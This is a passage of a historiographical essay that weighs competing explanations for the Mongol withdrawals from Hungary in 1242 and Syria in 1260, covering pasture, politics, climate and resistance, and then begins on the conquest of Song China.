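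The larger casualty figures are mostly worthless. Frederick of Austria wrote in July 1241 that 300 Mongols had died on his border, and two weeks later he raised the number to 700. A sixteenth-century chronicler claimed that Croatian nobles had killed 56,000 Mongols at Grobnik, in a battle that seems never to have happened. A modern Romanian historian gave the same figure for another victory, in 1256, and cited a letter that mentions no battle. In the nineteenth century the Czech philologist Václav Hanka forged a medieval poem about a victory over the Mongols, and the archivist Antonín Boček forged ten charters about the invasion. Pow exposes several of these inventions but thinks historians have become too sceptical and now dismiss genuine Mongol setbacks as well.

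He makes a reasonable case for two Mongol defeats. Ibn Sa'id, a Muslim geographer who spent time at the court of the Ilkhanate, wrote that Hungarians, Germans and others had beaten the Mongols near Šibenik, on the Dalmatian coast. The Syriac historian Bar Hebraeus reported that a king of the Franks had defeated Batu on the border of Bulgaria. The king was presumably Baldwin II, the crusader emperor of Constantinople, since an Austrian chronicler wrote that Baldwin won one battle against the Mongols and lost the next. Neither Ibn Sa'id nor Bar Hebraeus had an obvious reason to flatter Latin Christians. But the fighting near Šibenik must date from about March 1242, and any battle in Bulgaria from later. By then Batu's main army was already leaving, so these defeats can't have caused his decision to withdraw, though they may have discouraged him from coming back.

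### What archaeologists have found

Excavations since the 1990s have revealed more resistance than Roger and Thomas of Split described, though much of it failed. At Tázlár, Csengele and Szank, on the plain east of the Danube, the archaeologist Szabolcs Rosta has identified rings of large ditches around stone churches, with bodies, weapons and coins from the time of the invasion. The Mongols overran all three sites. The ditches fit Roger's account of Pereg, where the attackers had to fill a moat to get in. A similar triple ring at Perkáta, west of the river, shows no sign of a siege.

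Most of the destruction was on the Great Hungarian Plain. Laszlovszky and colleagues know of only one massacre site west of the Danube, a farm or manor beside a busy ford near Dunaföldvár. In the far west, a dense network of thirteenth-century brick churches suggests that many villages survived with enough people and money to keep their churches or build new ones. Estimates of how many Hungarians died range from about a tenth of the population to half, but Laszlovszky and colleagues consider the debate futile because nobody knows how many people lived there before the invasion.

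The ditched churches support the military explanation because each had to be taken separately, which used up time the Mongols needed elsewhere. But the bodies are the defenders', so they can't be used to estimate Mongol losses. The light damage in the west shows that Batu had conquered only part of a functioning kingdom, and almost as soon as he left, Béla was strong enough to attack Austria and recover his western counties. The damage doesn't prove that the Hungarians beat the Mongols in the west, though, because the occupation was so short.

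### Conquest, plunder or a first blow?

Pow and Yurasov both argue that Batu lowered his aims during the campaign. Yurasov distinguishes three kinds of nomadic invasion: reconnaissance, plunder meant to frighten the survivors into paying tribute, and conquest followed by annexation. He sees all three in Hungary. Scouts tested the frontier in March 1241, then Batu defeated the royal army and set up an administration, which points to annexation. Yurasov thinks the steady weakening of the army made Batu turn from annexation to plunder in early 1242, when Esztergom, Székesfehérvár and Pannonhalma held out.

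The sequence of events is convincing, but the proposed cause is less so. Yurasov cites Carpini and an Armenian king for the losses and admits that the chronicles have no specific information about resistance by the Hungarian population. The admission is overstated, given what Roger wrote about Pereg, but it leaves Yurasov with little evidence that the army was wearing out. The Mongols also routinely conscripted the peoples they conquered. Simon of Saint-Quentin, the Dominican envoy, heard a few years later that Batu had 160,000 Mongols and 440,000 other troops. The totals are not credible, though the proportions may be roughly right. After leaving Hungary, the supposedly exhausted army fought through the following winter.

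Pow's 2025 book, *Conquest and Withdrawal*, is more moderate than his 2012 thesis. According to Jack Wilson's review, Pow now argues that Batu chose to leave after reassessing the campaign. Years of battles and sieges had worn down his army and many more castles lay ahead, so he put off the conquest until the Mongols could return with a larger force. Pow does not claim that the Europeans defeated the Mongols, and he even suggests that the Mongols overestimated the danger of a European attack.

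In his dissertation, Pow had also attributed the withdrawal to the princes' quarrels, worry about Ögedei's health, bad omens from the shamans and revolts in conquered territory. The omens are a guess for 1242, though a decade later William of Rubruck, a Franciscan who visited Möngke, heard that the soothsayers would not let the Mongols return to Hungary. The evidence for revolts is better. Rashid al-Din recorded that the Kipchaks, a steppe people Europeans called Cumans, rebelled in 1242 and fought one of Batu's brothers, and that the Mongols pursued them into the northern Caucasus the next year. Batu's army spent the winter of 1242–43 in the same region. Sebők thinks the need to secure such half-conquered lands was probably the most serious reason for the withdrawal. This explanation fits the army's later movements better than a summons to Mongolia does, but nobody knows whether the revolt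 had begun before Batu decided to leave.

Supporters of the gradual-conquest view doubt that Batu changed his mind. Timothy May, a historian of Mongol warfare, compares Mongol strategy to a tsunami, in which an army floods a country, devastates it and draws back, and a later wave finishes the conquest. Pow objects that the Mongols had no reason to prefer five campaigns to one, and that they usually came back because a country had resisted or rebelled. Korea's rulers, for example, submitted early but then killed Mongol officials and moved their government to an island, and the Mongols had to keep invading until the 1250s.

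The Mongols also demanded more than a first strike would require. Before the invasion they sent Béla a letter demanding his submission, and Emperor Frederick II heard that they had ordered Béla to surrender himself and his kingdom. Roger learned as a prisoner that they had given up a plan to attack Germany. This evidence, together with the occupation officials, makes it unlikely that the Mongols planned a one-year raid. Gradual conquest better describes what they hoped for after 1242 than what they had intended in 1241.

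### Why no equal invasion followed

Pow argues that the Mongols never sent another invasion on that scale because their empire broke up, which is a good explanation if Batu meant to come back. When the Golden Horde invaded Hungary in 1285, it could no longer call on all four branches of Chinggis's family.

Hungary was also much harder to invade by that time. Fügedi counted between 147 and 172 new castles built there from 1242 to 1300. After the invasion, Béla wrote to Innocent IV that he was fortifying the Danube, which he called the "water of resistance". He moved townspeople from Pest to the hill of Buda, across the river, and his queen paid for a castle on the heights at Visegrád. The survivors clearly believed that stone walls on high ground worked against the Mongols.

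Most of the new castles, however, were near the Austrian and Bohemian borders, far from where the next Mongol army would arrive. Laszlovszky and colleagues explain that the west still had the people and money to build them, as well as more suitable sites. Some nobles presumably also wanted protection from their Christian neighbours. The castles help explain why the second invasion met much stronger resistance, but they are only indirect evidence of why Batu withdrew in 1242.

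The Mongols may still have been capable of taking Hungary. Wilson points out in his review that if they had failed to cross the Yangzi, historians would now call the river an impassable barrier to steppe cavalry, and could cite earlier northern dynasties that failed to hold land beyond it.

### Ranking the explanations for 1242

The military explanation has the best evidence, if it does not depend on huge losses. The Danube delayed the army for more than nine months, several strongholds held out, and the king escaped. Chinese and European accounts independently describe Mongol commanders who found Hungary dangerous. No reliable witness, however, connects any of this to Batu's decision to withdraw.

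Politics ranks second among the reasons for leaving, since the princes were quarrelling, some contingents had already left and there was unrest in the conquered steppe. News of Ögedei's death, the textbook explanation, probably reached Batu too late to cause the withdrawal, although Carpini, an early witness, supports it. Pasture ranks third. It was probably short at the end of winter, but the evidence that the plain was too small for the army is poor. Weather ranks last because the best records cover the wrong season and the clearest effect of the cold was to let the Mongols cross the Danube.

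Some of these causes would have made each other worse. A grass shortage too mild to drive the army out of Hungary could still have kept it from besieging a dozen castles in March, and trouble in the east would have made a long war of sieges even less attractive. This combination is the most plausible explanation, though it remains an inference. It is hard to reconcile with Sinor's theory that Hungary was too poor a base, and it does not require an urgent recall to Mongolia.

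Defended water and high ground therefore certainly delayed the Mongols in Hungary and probably helped to turn them back. The Mongols never overcame these obstacles there, and their army of 1285 also withdrew. Chinese infantry, engineers and ships helped them overcome similar obstacles in Song China.

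## Summer grass and water in Syria

The Mongol commander Hülegü conquered most of Syria in the first weeks of 1260, then went back to Azerbaijan in the spring with most of his army. He later told the king of France that the grazing had run out. On 3 September the small force he had left behind lost a battle at Ain Jalut, in Palestine, and the Mongols lost Syria as a result. The older explanation for Hülegü's departure is the death of the Great Khan Möngke, so historians have to choose between politics and pasture, as they do for Batu's departure from Hungary eighteen years earlier. The evidence is better for Syria because Hülegü himself cited the grazing, while no witness connected Batu's departure with a lack of grass.

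### A conquest and a withdrawal

Hülegü's army crossed the Euphrates around the turn of the year. Aleppo refused to surrender, and the siege began on 18 January. The city fell within a week, but the citadel held out for another month. Hama and Homs submitted, and the ruler of Syria fled. Kitbuqa, one of Hülegü's most trusted generals, entered Damascus in February. Mongol raiders rode as far south as Gaza.

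The Mamluks had seized power in Egypt, beyond Gaza, in 1250. They were slave-soldiers, mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, whose owners had converted them to Islam and trained them as cavalry. Hülegü sent their sultan, Qutuz, a letter demanding submission, and Qutuz had the envoys who brought it cut in half.

By then most of the Mongols had gone. Amitai-Preiss, in *Mongols and Mamluks* (1995), places Hülegü at Saruj, east of the Euphrates, in mid-spring. He reached Akhlat, on Lake Van, on 6 or 7 June and went on to Azerbaijan. The invading army had a nominal strength of 60,000, and Amitai-Preiss estimates that Kitbuqa kept 10,000 to 12,000 men. The main army's departure and the garrison's small size both need explaining, and they may have had different causes.

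### Möngke's death

Möngke died in August 1259, on campaign against Song China. Rashid al-Din linked his death to Hülegü's withdrawal from Syria. In an excerpt from his history that De Re Militari published in English as *Jumi’u’t-Tawarikh, The Battle of ‘Ayn Jalut (September 8, 1260)* (2013), Qutuz tells his officers that Hülegü would have added Egypt to his conquests but for the news of his brother's death. Rashid al-Din can hardly have known what Qutuz said in council in Cairo. In another De Re Militari excerpt, envoys from the east bring the news, and Hülegü hides his grief, posts Kitbuqa to protect Syria and leaves Aleppo. Al-Nuwayri, an Egyptian historian, wrongly wrote that Hülegü went back to Karakorum to claim the throne.

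Hülegü's movements do not suggest that he was hurrying to claim a throne. He executed a captive prince at Saruj, east of the Euphrates. The prince's city had fallen on 7 April and his head reached Syria on 10 May, so Hülegü must have recrossed the river by early May at the latest. He then took at least four weeks to reach Akhlat, about 400 kilometres away in a straight line. Amitai-Preiss points out that a commander who wanted to follow events in Mongolia would have gone on at least as far as Khurasan, in north-eastern Iran, because Azerbaijan was hardly any closer than Syria. There was also no open war of succession when Hülegü left. Qubilai had himself proclaimed Great Khan only after that, in May 1260, and Ariq Böke followed about a month later, although Hülegü may have heard earlier that his brothers were at odds.

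Amitai-Preiss prefers a different political explanation. Möngke's death had deprived Hülegü of his protector, and he may have wanted most of his army in Azerbaijan in case Berke, the khan of the Golden Horde, tried to enforce his family's claim to it. Smith objects that the fighting did not start until later, but this isn't decisive, because Hülegü could have feared a war two years before it began. The political and pasture explanations are hard to separate because Azerbaijan was both the disputed territory and the best summer pasture in the region. Hülegü would have gone there at the same time of year whether he was worried about Berke or about grass.

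### Hülegü's letter to Louis IX

In a Latin letter to Louis IX of France proposing an alliance against the Mamluks, Hülegü wrote that most of his army had left Syria because it had used up the fodder and grazing. Some modern works, including Büntgen and Di Cosmo's article on Hungary, misdate the letter to 1260, perhaps because the events it describes took place that year. The letter was written at Maragha, in Azerbaijan, on 10 April 1262, according to Borbone's study of its opening salutation, *Syro-Mongolian greetings for the King of France*.

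In the spring of 1260 Hülegü was a victorious general with nothing to excuse, but by the time he wrote his letter in April 1262 he had lost Syria and needed French help to recover it. His own withdrawal had also exposed Kitbuqa. Amitai-Preiss therefore advises caution about the letter. Hülegü was also on the brink of war with his cousin, the ruler of the Golden Horde, and would hardly have told a possible ally that he had gone home for fear of him.

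Still, a shortage of pasture would have been an odd excuse to invent, because Hülegü was asking Louis to fight beside him in the Levant while admitting that his own cavalry could not stay there for long. His earlier behaviour also supports his explanation. He took Baghdad in February 1258 and led most of his army back to the highlands of Iran in March, although Möngke was still alive and nobody was disputing the throne.

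In a 1985 article, David Morgan argued, relying mainly on the letter, that Syria could not feed Hülegü's army. He also collected scattered remarks by chroniclers, such as Bar Hebraeus's mention of hot weather during a Mongol attack on Aleppo in 1244. Smith had independently reached much the same conclusion a year earlier by calculating how much the ponies would have eaten and drunk. In both accounts, the shortage limited the size of the army the Mongols could bring into Syria and, after a victory, kept them from leaving enough men to hold the country.

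### What 300,000 ponies needed

Smith based his calculation on an army of 60,000 men with five ponies each, or 300,000 ponies. Each pony needed 9.33 pounds (4.2 kilograms) of grass a day, dry weight. He had no yields for Syrian pasture, so he used a figure for good pasture in Inner Asia, 534 pounds an acre (about 600 kilograms a hectare) a year. At that yield, the herd would have eaten a full year's growth from about 21 square kilometres every day. It would also have drunk 1.5 million US gallons (5.7 million litres) of water a day.

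Smith later suggested that Mongol divisions could usually field only about seven men in ten, which would reduce Hülegü's army to about 40,000. The table applies his rates to both estimates, to Kitbuqa's garrison and to the army that Hülegü's great-grandson Ghazan led into Syria in 1299.

| Force | Men | Ponies | Dry grass per day (tonnes) | Year's growth eaten per day (square kilometres) | Water per day (million litres) |
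|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hülegü, nominal strength | 60,000 | 300,000 | 1,270 | 21 | 5.7 |
| Hülegü, Smith's lower estimate | 40,000 | 200,000 | 850 | 14 | 3.8 |
| Kitbuqa | 10,000 | 50,000 | 210 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Ghazan, 1299 | 65,000 | 325,000 | 1,380 | 23 | 6.2 |

Smith's pasture figures work out at about 6.4 acres per pony per year, which is probably too little for the dry Syrian steppe. This is near the bottom of the range that Haw proposed for horses and about a quarter of what Sinor allowed in his later calculation for Hungary. Smith's figures also depend on the ponies eating all the grass.

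The water figures are much less reliable. Smith gave average flows of 1.8 million gallons a day for the Quwaiq, the river of Aleppo, 2.2 million for the rivers of Damascus and 7.1 million for the Orontes at Homs. The Damascus rivers drop to about half their average in the dry season, and he assumed the other two do the same. On these numbers, only the Orontes could have watered Hülegü's full army in summer. But 7.1 million gallons a day is about 0.3 cubic metres a second, which is little more than a brook. The modern Orontes brings about 400 million cubic metres a year out of Lebanon, roughly forty times as much. Smith or his source probably got the units wrong.

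The Orontes could therefore have watered any army the Mongols brought, but the need for water would still have limited where their ponies could graze. Much of the steppe away from the rivers has no water in summer, and a pony that drinks every day can't graze far from the bank, so an army in July could use only the part of Syria's grass within reach of water.

### The whole of Syria, or the plain around Homs

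Amitai-Preiss accepts that a Mongol soldier usually brought five ponies, but he thinks Smith and Morgan exaggerated the shortage. Some of the invaders were Georgians and Armenians, who probably brought one horse each. In 1281 auxiliaries like these may have made up more than a third of the army. The Mongols could also feed their animals from captured granaries, such as those the people of Aleppo abandoned that year, or turn them loose on standing crops. They could take over the local nomads' pastures, which by Smith's own figures supported the herds of 80,000 nomads in about 1950. They hardly touched the grazing in Lebanon, along the coast or in the Jordan valley.

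He also objects that large numbers of Turkmen, nomads who kept horses and sheep much as the Mongols did, settled in northern Syria with their herds during these years, so that way of life was possible there. He adds that the Mongols invaded repeatedly, and that if they had known the land could not support them, they would have been condemning themselves to fail each time.

In his reply, Smith concedes that Syria as a whole had enough grass. In 1949 it had livestock equivalent to eight million sheep, while even Ghazan's 325,000 ponies were equivalent to only 1.6 million. But the Mongols could use all the grass only by scattering their army from Aleppo to Damascus, two weeks' march apart, and the Mamluks could then attack one part at a time. To stay together in summer, the Mongols had to camp by the Orontes near Homs or Hama. Smith measured the steppe within reach of that stretch of river at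 about 1,600 square miles (4,100 square kilometres). At his figure for Inner Asian grass yields, this would have fed 325,000 ponies for six months.

His answers to the other objections are less convincing. The Turkmen played a small part in Mamluk wars, and he infers from this that they could not keep enough horses in Syria, but the Mamluks may have had other reasons for not relying on them. He argues that the Mongols kept invading because they hoped to destroy the Mamluk army so thoroughly that a small garrison could then hold Syria. That is possible, but it means that the Mongols thought they could overcome the problem of grass.

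Smith's figures also support one of Amitai-Preiss's main points. Grass can explain why Hülegü did not keep 60,000 men in Syria, but not why he left only about 10,000 under Kitbuqa. If the plain around Homs and Hama could feed 325,000 ponies for half a year, it could feed about 160,000 for a whole year, enough for some 32,000 men. The true number would have been lower, because the grass there grows with the winter rain and is dry by summer, and Hülegü's army had already eaten some of it. But even 16,000 men would have been more than Kitbuqa had, and the plain was only one part of Syria. Amitai-Preiss suggests that Hülegü had poor intelligence, underestimated the Egyptians and wanted most of his men in Azerbaijan.

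### The battle of Ain Jalut

According to Bar Hebraeus, Qutuz marched when he heard that Hülegü had gone and that Kitbuqa had only 10,000 men. He left Cairo on 26 July. Many of his officers did not want to cross the Egyptian frontier, but he shamed them into it by declaring that he would fight the Mongols alone. The crusaders at Acre, on the coast of Palestine, stayed officially neutral but sent supplies to his camp.

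Kitbuqa was in the Biqa valley, in present-day eastern Lebanon. His men were spread over the country, probably for grazing as well as garrison duty, so he had to gather them before moving south. He took up a position near the spring of Ain Jalut, below Mount Gilboa, where his horses had water, pasture and open ground.

The Mongols attacked first and broke the Mamluk left. Qutuz rallied his men, came close to defeat in a second attack, and then led a charge that won the battle. Kitbuqa died, and most of his army died or fled. A Syrian prince, al-Ashraf Musa of Homs, had helped the Mamluks by deserting the Mongol left early in the fighting.

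Rashid al-Din gives a different account, in which Qutuz pretended to retreat and drew the Mongols into an ambush. Amitai-Preiss rejects this version because the Mongols had reached the spring first. Rashid al-Din also says that Kitbuqa was taken alive and boasted to Qutuz that Hülegü had 300,000 more horsemen like him. Smith thinks the speech was invented and reflects the confidence of the Ilkhanid court some forty years later.

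Amitai-Preiss thinks Qutuz had about 10,000 Egyptian troops, plus an unknown number of Syrian refugees, Turkmen, Kurds and bedouin. Smith puts the armies at perhaps 12,000 Mamluks against 5,000 to 7,000 Mongols, since Kitbuqa's division was probably below strength. The Mamluks therefore seem to have had the larger army, but not an overwhelming one. Older histories gave them 120,000 men, a misreading of 12,000 in a Persian chronicle.

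Hülegü's withdrawal left Kitbuqa outnumbered, but Smith also attributes much of the Mamluks' success to their horses and training. Egypt had too little pasture for large herds, so the Mamluks kept fewer horses and raised them on fodder. A Mamluk's horse probably weighed about 1,000 pounds, two-thirds more than a Mongol pony, and could carry a man in armour. The Mamluks also practised shooting from a standing horse, and the best of them could loose three arrows in a second and a half. A Mongol archer at full gallop needed about four seconds between shots and had to come within some thirty yards to shoot accurately, while a Mamluk could hit him at seventy-five yards.

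Amitai-Preiss doubts that the difference was so great, especially in 1260. Qutuz had been sultan for less than a year, too short to build up a large corps of his own, and much of his army had never had the best training. Baybars, who commanded the Mamluk vanguard before the battle and soon afterwards murdered Qutuz and took his throne, came to share these doubts. An official who was with him in 1277 reported that, after a victory in Anatolia, Baybars admitted he had once expected 10,000 of his men to beat 30,000 Mongols, but 7,000 Mongols had nearly beaten his entire army.

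Command also mattered, independently of pasture. Qutuz persuaded a frightened army to march, made peace with his old enemy Baybars, and twice rallied a line that was giving way. If Kitbuqa had won, historians would probably regard the withdrawal of 1260 as an ordinary move to summer pasture, like the one from Baghdad.

### The Samalas eruption

Smith and Morgan based their case on a normal Syrian summer. Di Cosmo, Wagner and Büntgen (2021), in *Climate and Environmental Context of the Mongol Invasion of Syria*, propose that the weather in these years was unusual. Around 1257, the Samalas volcano in Indonesia produced what was probably the largest eruption of the past 2,500 years, judging from the sulphate it left in polar ice. In their hypothesis, the eruption made the Middle East cooler and wetter in 1258 and 1259. More grass grew on the Syrian steppe, so Hülegü could bring more horses than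 the land normally supported. The horses stripped the pasture, hot and dry weather returned in the summer of 1260, and most of the army had to leave.

No tree-ring record from Syria covers these years, so Di Cosmo and his co-authors used records from elsewhere. Their four summer temperature series cover the Pyrenees, the Swiss Alps, the Altai mountains and Eurasia as a whole. All four show sharp cooling in 1258, but temperatures in the Pyrenees and the Alps were almost back to normal the next year. Five series from Morocco, Greece and Turkey record moisture in the growing season. Together they suggest wetter conditions from 1259 to 1261, though nothing exceptional for the thirteenth century.

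To fill the gap, the researchers used two global climate models that include the eruption. One run of the first model shows the Middle East wetter than average from the autumn of 1258 to the spring of 1260, with some areas of Europe and the Mediterranean up to seven degrees colder in the intervening winter. Three runs of the second model show a broadly similar response, but their rainfall patterns are less clear. Such models can estimate how a large eruption tends to affect the weather but, as Di Cosmo and colleagues acknowledge, they cannot reproduce the weather of a particular year, because much of it depends on chance variations in the atmosphere and oceans.

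The evidence therefore suggests, but does not prove, that Syria was wetter before the invasion. A little written evidence supports this, since parts of upper Mesopotamia seem to have been unusually green in the autumn of 1259. The evidence for the other half of the hypothesis, a return to heat and drought, is poor. The tree rings point to wetter growing seasons in 1260 and 1261 as well, and in the first model the summer of 1260 is still cooler than normal.

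A bigger problem is that, by the study's own chronology, most of the army went back to Iran in March or April 1260, so a dry summer that year cannot have caused the withdrawal. Hülegü could only have acted on what he expected the summer to be like, and summers in inland Syria are hot and almost rainless in any year, with or without a volcanic eruption.

Di Cosmo and colleagues also suggest that Kitbuqa's horses were probably the most that Syria could support, and note that the country had about 50,000 horses in 1983. But few Syrians needed a horse by then, so that number doesn't show how many the land could feed. Di Cosmo and colleagues call their climate analysis preliminary, yet they conclude that overgrazing and dry conditions "forced" the Mongols to withdraw most of their army. Overgrazing is plausible, and Hülegü complained of it, but there isn't enough support for the claim about dry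 conditions.

### Ghazan's victory in 1299

The campaign of 1299–1300 tests the pasture explanation better than the campaign of 1260, because no Great Khan had died and the Mongols beat the main Mamluk army. The campaign of 1281 does not show whether a Mongol army could have stayed in Syria, because the Ilkhanid force of perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 lost to a Mamluk army of similar size near Homs.

Smith came to think the Golden Horde was enough of a threat to hold the Ilkhans back, though he had once thought it too weak. An invasion of Syria depended on the five or six divisions based in Azerbaijan, and at least four of these also had to guard against an attack from the north. By 1299 the Golden Horde was busy with a civil war. Ghazan could call up 5,000 men from each of thirteen divisions, 65,000 in all, and ordered each man to bring five mounts and six months' rations.

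Ghazan reached the Hama region on 20 December. At Wadi al-Khaznadar, near Homs, the Mamluks surprised the Mongols while their horses were grazing. The Mongols dismounted, took cover behind their ponies and shot down the Mamluks' horses, which had no armour. They won the battle, and the Mamluks fled in disorder. Mongol raiders crossed Palestine as they had in 1260. But early in 1300 Ghazan took most of his army home, and within a few months the Mongols had given up Syria again.

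Ghazan's chief minister, Rashid al-Din, wrote that Ghazan left Syria because the hot season was approaching. The historian Het'um blamed an attack by the Mongols of Central Asia. Smith dismisses this as an excuse, because those Mongols were themselves under attack from the east at the time. Het'um also blamed a later failure in Syria on the Central Asian leader Qaidu, who had by then been dead for more than a year. Rashid al-Din had an interest in protecting Ghazan's reputation, but he was in a better position to know, and his account fits the army's rations, which would have lasted only until April. Ghazan had evidently planned from the start to leave by summer.

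By Smith's calculation, the grass around Homs and Hama would have lasted until June, and Ghazan left months earlier, so hunger did not drive him out. He was following the usual seasonal pattern, which in this region meant summers in the highlands of Greater Armenia, according to Marco Polo. Het'um assured the crusaders that the Mongols would make good allies because they wanted only winter pasture in the Levant.

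The Mamluks used this pattern. They attacked the crusaders and the Armenians of Cilicia in spring and summer, when the Mongols were far away. They sent men to burn the grass in northern Iraq and south-eastern Anatolia, and they strengthened al-Bira and al-Rahba, two fortresses on the Euphrates. Smith thinks these were meant to keep Mongol families and flocks from wintering nearby, since an invading army could ride past the fortresses.

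A large enough Mongol army could win in Syria but could not easily stay for the summer. A smaller garrison could stay, as Kitbuqa's did in 1260, but it had to be strong enough to face the Mamluks alone. A garrison twice the size of Kitbuqa's might have been enough in 1260 and could probably have found grass. Baybars then enlarged the Mamluk army from about 10,000 cavalry to 30,000 or more. A garrison to match it would have needed all the pasture around Homs and Hama by Smith's figures, and probably more in a dry year. Even after a victory like Ghazan's, the Mongols could not count on the surviving Mamluks staying away.

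The amount of summer pasture within reach of a concentrated army limited the Mongols in Syria. The evidence for this is stronger than in Hungary, because Hülegü and Rashid al-Din both gave it as the reason for leaving, and the Mongols had withdrawn from Baghdad in the same way in 1258. The lack of pasture explains well why the main armies left, but it explains only part of the size of Kitbuqa's garrison and hardly explains the Mamluk victory at Ain Jalut. The Mongols never overcame this limit, though Ghazan's forces returned in the winter of 1300–01 and in 1303, when the Mamluks defeated them. A last invasion failed in 1312, and in 1323 the Ilkhanate made peace and left Syria to the Mamluks.

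## Rivers, walls and heat in Southern Song China

Southern China was even worse country for cavalry than Syria, where the Mongols never found a way to keep a large army through the summer. They still conquered it, in a war that lasted from 1235 to 1279. The Song dynasty had ruled most of China until the 1120s, when it lost the north to the Jurchen, a people from Manchuria who ruled there as the Jin dynasty. The Song court then moved to Hangzhou, south of the Yangzi. The Mongols destroyed the Jin in 1234 with the help of a Song army, and within a year they were fighting the Song.

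Even without the north, the Song state was enormous. Pow cites an estimate of about 125 million people for the whole of China in the early thirteenth century, most of them in Song territory. Hangzhou had perhaps 1.5 million people when Venice had about 100,000. Kings and Generals, a history podcast, puts the Song army at 700,000 or more, with a large navy. A war against such a large state would have been long on any terrain, so rice fields and rivers can't account for all forty-four years of the war.

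### What the south did to a cavalry army

Flooded rice fields probably hindered Mongol tactics more than they deprived Mongol horses of food. Farmers kept the fields under water for much of the growing season, so horsemen had to follow the narrow banks between the paddies, where they could not spread out, surround an enemy or pretend to flee. Farmers also used nearly all the flat land for crops, which left little open pasture. But an army that came after the harvest could take rice and straw from the villages, and would find many of the fields drained.

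The Song had hardly any cavalry. They may have had only two horses for every ten cavalrymen, according to *The Mongol Siege of Xiangyang and Fan-ch'eng and the Song military* (Hanson, 2004). They relied on infantry, some of whom trained with long two-handed swords to cut at a horse's legs and then its head. Their best crossbow was effective at about 150 metres.

Rivers were a bigger obstacle. The lower Yangzi is more than a kilometre wide in many places, and Song warships patrolled it. In 1161 a Jin emperor tried to cross with a large army but lost to the Song fleet, and his own officers killed him soon afterwards. According to an earlier episode of Kings and Generals (2020), the Jin never gained land beyond the Huai, the river north of the Yangzi that formed their border with the Song. Like the Mongols, the Jin had good cavalry, so their failure is evidence that horsemen alone could not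 conquer the south.

Most Song cities had thick walls of rammed earth, often faced with brick or stone. Marco Polo wrote that their moats were as wide as a bowshot. Pow points out that the cities usually stood on level ground, where Mongol siege methods worked best, and had no inner citadel to fall back on. But where a river served as the moat, an army camped outside the walls could not starve the city as long as the Song controlled the water, because boats could bring in food and soldiers.

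Heat and disease are harder to assess. Summers in the Yangzi basin are hot and humid, and Kings and Generals counts the climate among the main difficulties for the Mongols. The Mongols usually campaigned in autumn and winter, which gave the Song several months a year to repair walls and retake towns. But the best direct testimony that heat or sickness affected operations comes from only two summers, 1259 and 1275.

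### Early raids and the hill forts of Sichuan

In 1235 Ögedei gave his son Köchü command of the war against the Song. According to an account that Pow cites, he also gave Köchü twice as many troops as he sent west with Batu, whose campaign reached Hungary. Köchü died in 1236, a few months after he captured a town and killed its people. The sources contain no cause of death.

That year the Mongols sacked Chengdu, the chief city of Sichuan, and gained Xiangyang, a fortress city on the Han River, when its garrison mutinied. They held neither city for long. The Song general Meng Gong recovered Xiangyang about three years later, and the Mongols later needed more than four years to retake it. Their armies could evidently break into Song territory from the start, but they did not leave enough infantry to hold what they took.

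Sichuan mattered because an army that controlled it could build boats on the upper Yangzi and sail down into the Song heartland, behind the main defences. In 1242 the Song court gave command of the region to Yu Jie, who moved its defence onto the hills. He chose flat-topped heights with cliffs on most sides, usually above a river, and had soldiers and local people build stone walls around the top. Many of the sites had room for ponds and fields, and Yu Jie moved local governments into them. The system eventually grew to more than eighty forts, with eight large ones at its core.

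Each fort made the others harder to attack. Boats could carry supplies between the forts on the rivers, and a Mongol army that went past a fort left an enemy garrison behind it. As in Hungary, siege engines were of little use against high ground. A four-pronged Mongol attack on Sichuan failed in 1246, and Pow writes that the Mongols then avoided the area for a time. He compares the forts to the hilltop castles of Europe. The sites were similar, but a single commander had planned the Sichuan forts as a group, with the resources of a large state.

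### The march through Dali

Möngke became Great Khan in 1251 and spent much of his reign preparing for the Song war. His officials counted the empire's people and resources while his armies secured its borders. One of his first moves was to bypass the Yangzi defences. In 1253 his brother Qubilai led an army south along the edge of the Tibetan plateau to the kingdom of Dali, in what is now Yunnan. Qubilai's men crossed the upper Yangzi on rafts and inflated skins, far upstream of the Song fleet, and took Dali's capital around the end of the year.

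Qubilai went home and left the general Uriyangkhadai, a son of Sübe'etei, to subdue the rest of Yunnan. Uriyangkhadai marched into Đại Việt, in modern-day Vietnam, in the winter of 1257–58 but did not conquer it. National Geographic's *Kublai Khan did what Genghis could not—conquer China* (2020) wrongly credits Qubilai with conquering Vietnam in these years.

The historian John Herman has called the Dali campaign a "failed second front". Haw disagrees in *The deaths of two Khaghans*, pointing out that Uriyangkhadai successfully invaded the Song from the south in 1259, which historians have often overlooked. According to the official Yuan history, he had 3,000 Mongol cavalry and 10,000 soldiers from the peoples of the Dali region. He fought his way north nearly to the Yangzi, so the flanking route worked. But it had taken six years, and 13,000 men could not hold the country they had crossed.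 More than three-quarters of them were local troops, which shows how little the Mongols could rely on steppe horsemen in the far south.

### Möngke's death at Diaoyucheng

Möngke himself invaded Sichuan in 1258. In February 1259 he reached Diaoyucheng, one of Yu Jie's forts, on a steep hill where three rivers meet near Chongqing. He had perhaps 100,000 men, several times as many as the defenders. The siege lasted five months. Heavy spring rain slowed the attackers, and a stone killed Möngke's chief general.

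Möngke died on 11 August. Rashid al-Din wrote that the summer heat had brought dysentery and cholera to the army, killing many men, and that Möngke drank wine as a remedy until his own health failed. "Cholera" here need not mean the modern disease. But in a Chinese account, which Pow takes from the eighteenth-century French Jesuit Antoine Gaubil, Möngke led an assault in person. A storm blew the ladders down, and in the slaughter that followed people saw him covered in mortal wounds. Bar Hebraeus also wrote that he died of a wound.

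Pow thinks Möngke more likely died of wounds. Möngke had taken personal risks during the western campaign, and Rashid al-Din, who served Möngke's family, may have been afraid to write that the Song had killed a Great Khan. Pow also notes that in 1288 Qubilai angrily rejected a draft history of Möngke's reign because of its writers' lapses of memory, though nobody knows which passage offended him.

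These arguments are not strong enough to dismiss Rashid al-Din, who admitted that disease had devastated the army. The official history of the Yuan dynasty also counts against a sudden death in battle. It describes a night assault in early summer when ladders broke in the rain. This sounds like the attack in Gaubil's account, but the history does not mention a wound. It then reports that Möngke fell ill that month and died the next. Disease therefore has somewhat better support, although "ill" could be a polite word for wounded.

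On either account, Möngke died because the siege of a hill fort, Diaoyucheng, had kept him in the Sichuan lowlands into the summer. The siege had already failed when his death ended the campaign. Twelve days earlier, according to the same official history, he had left 3,000 men to watch the fort and sent the rest of the army against Chongqing.

### Qubilai crosses the Yangzi

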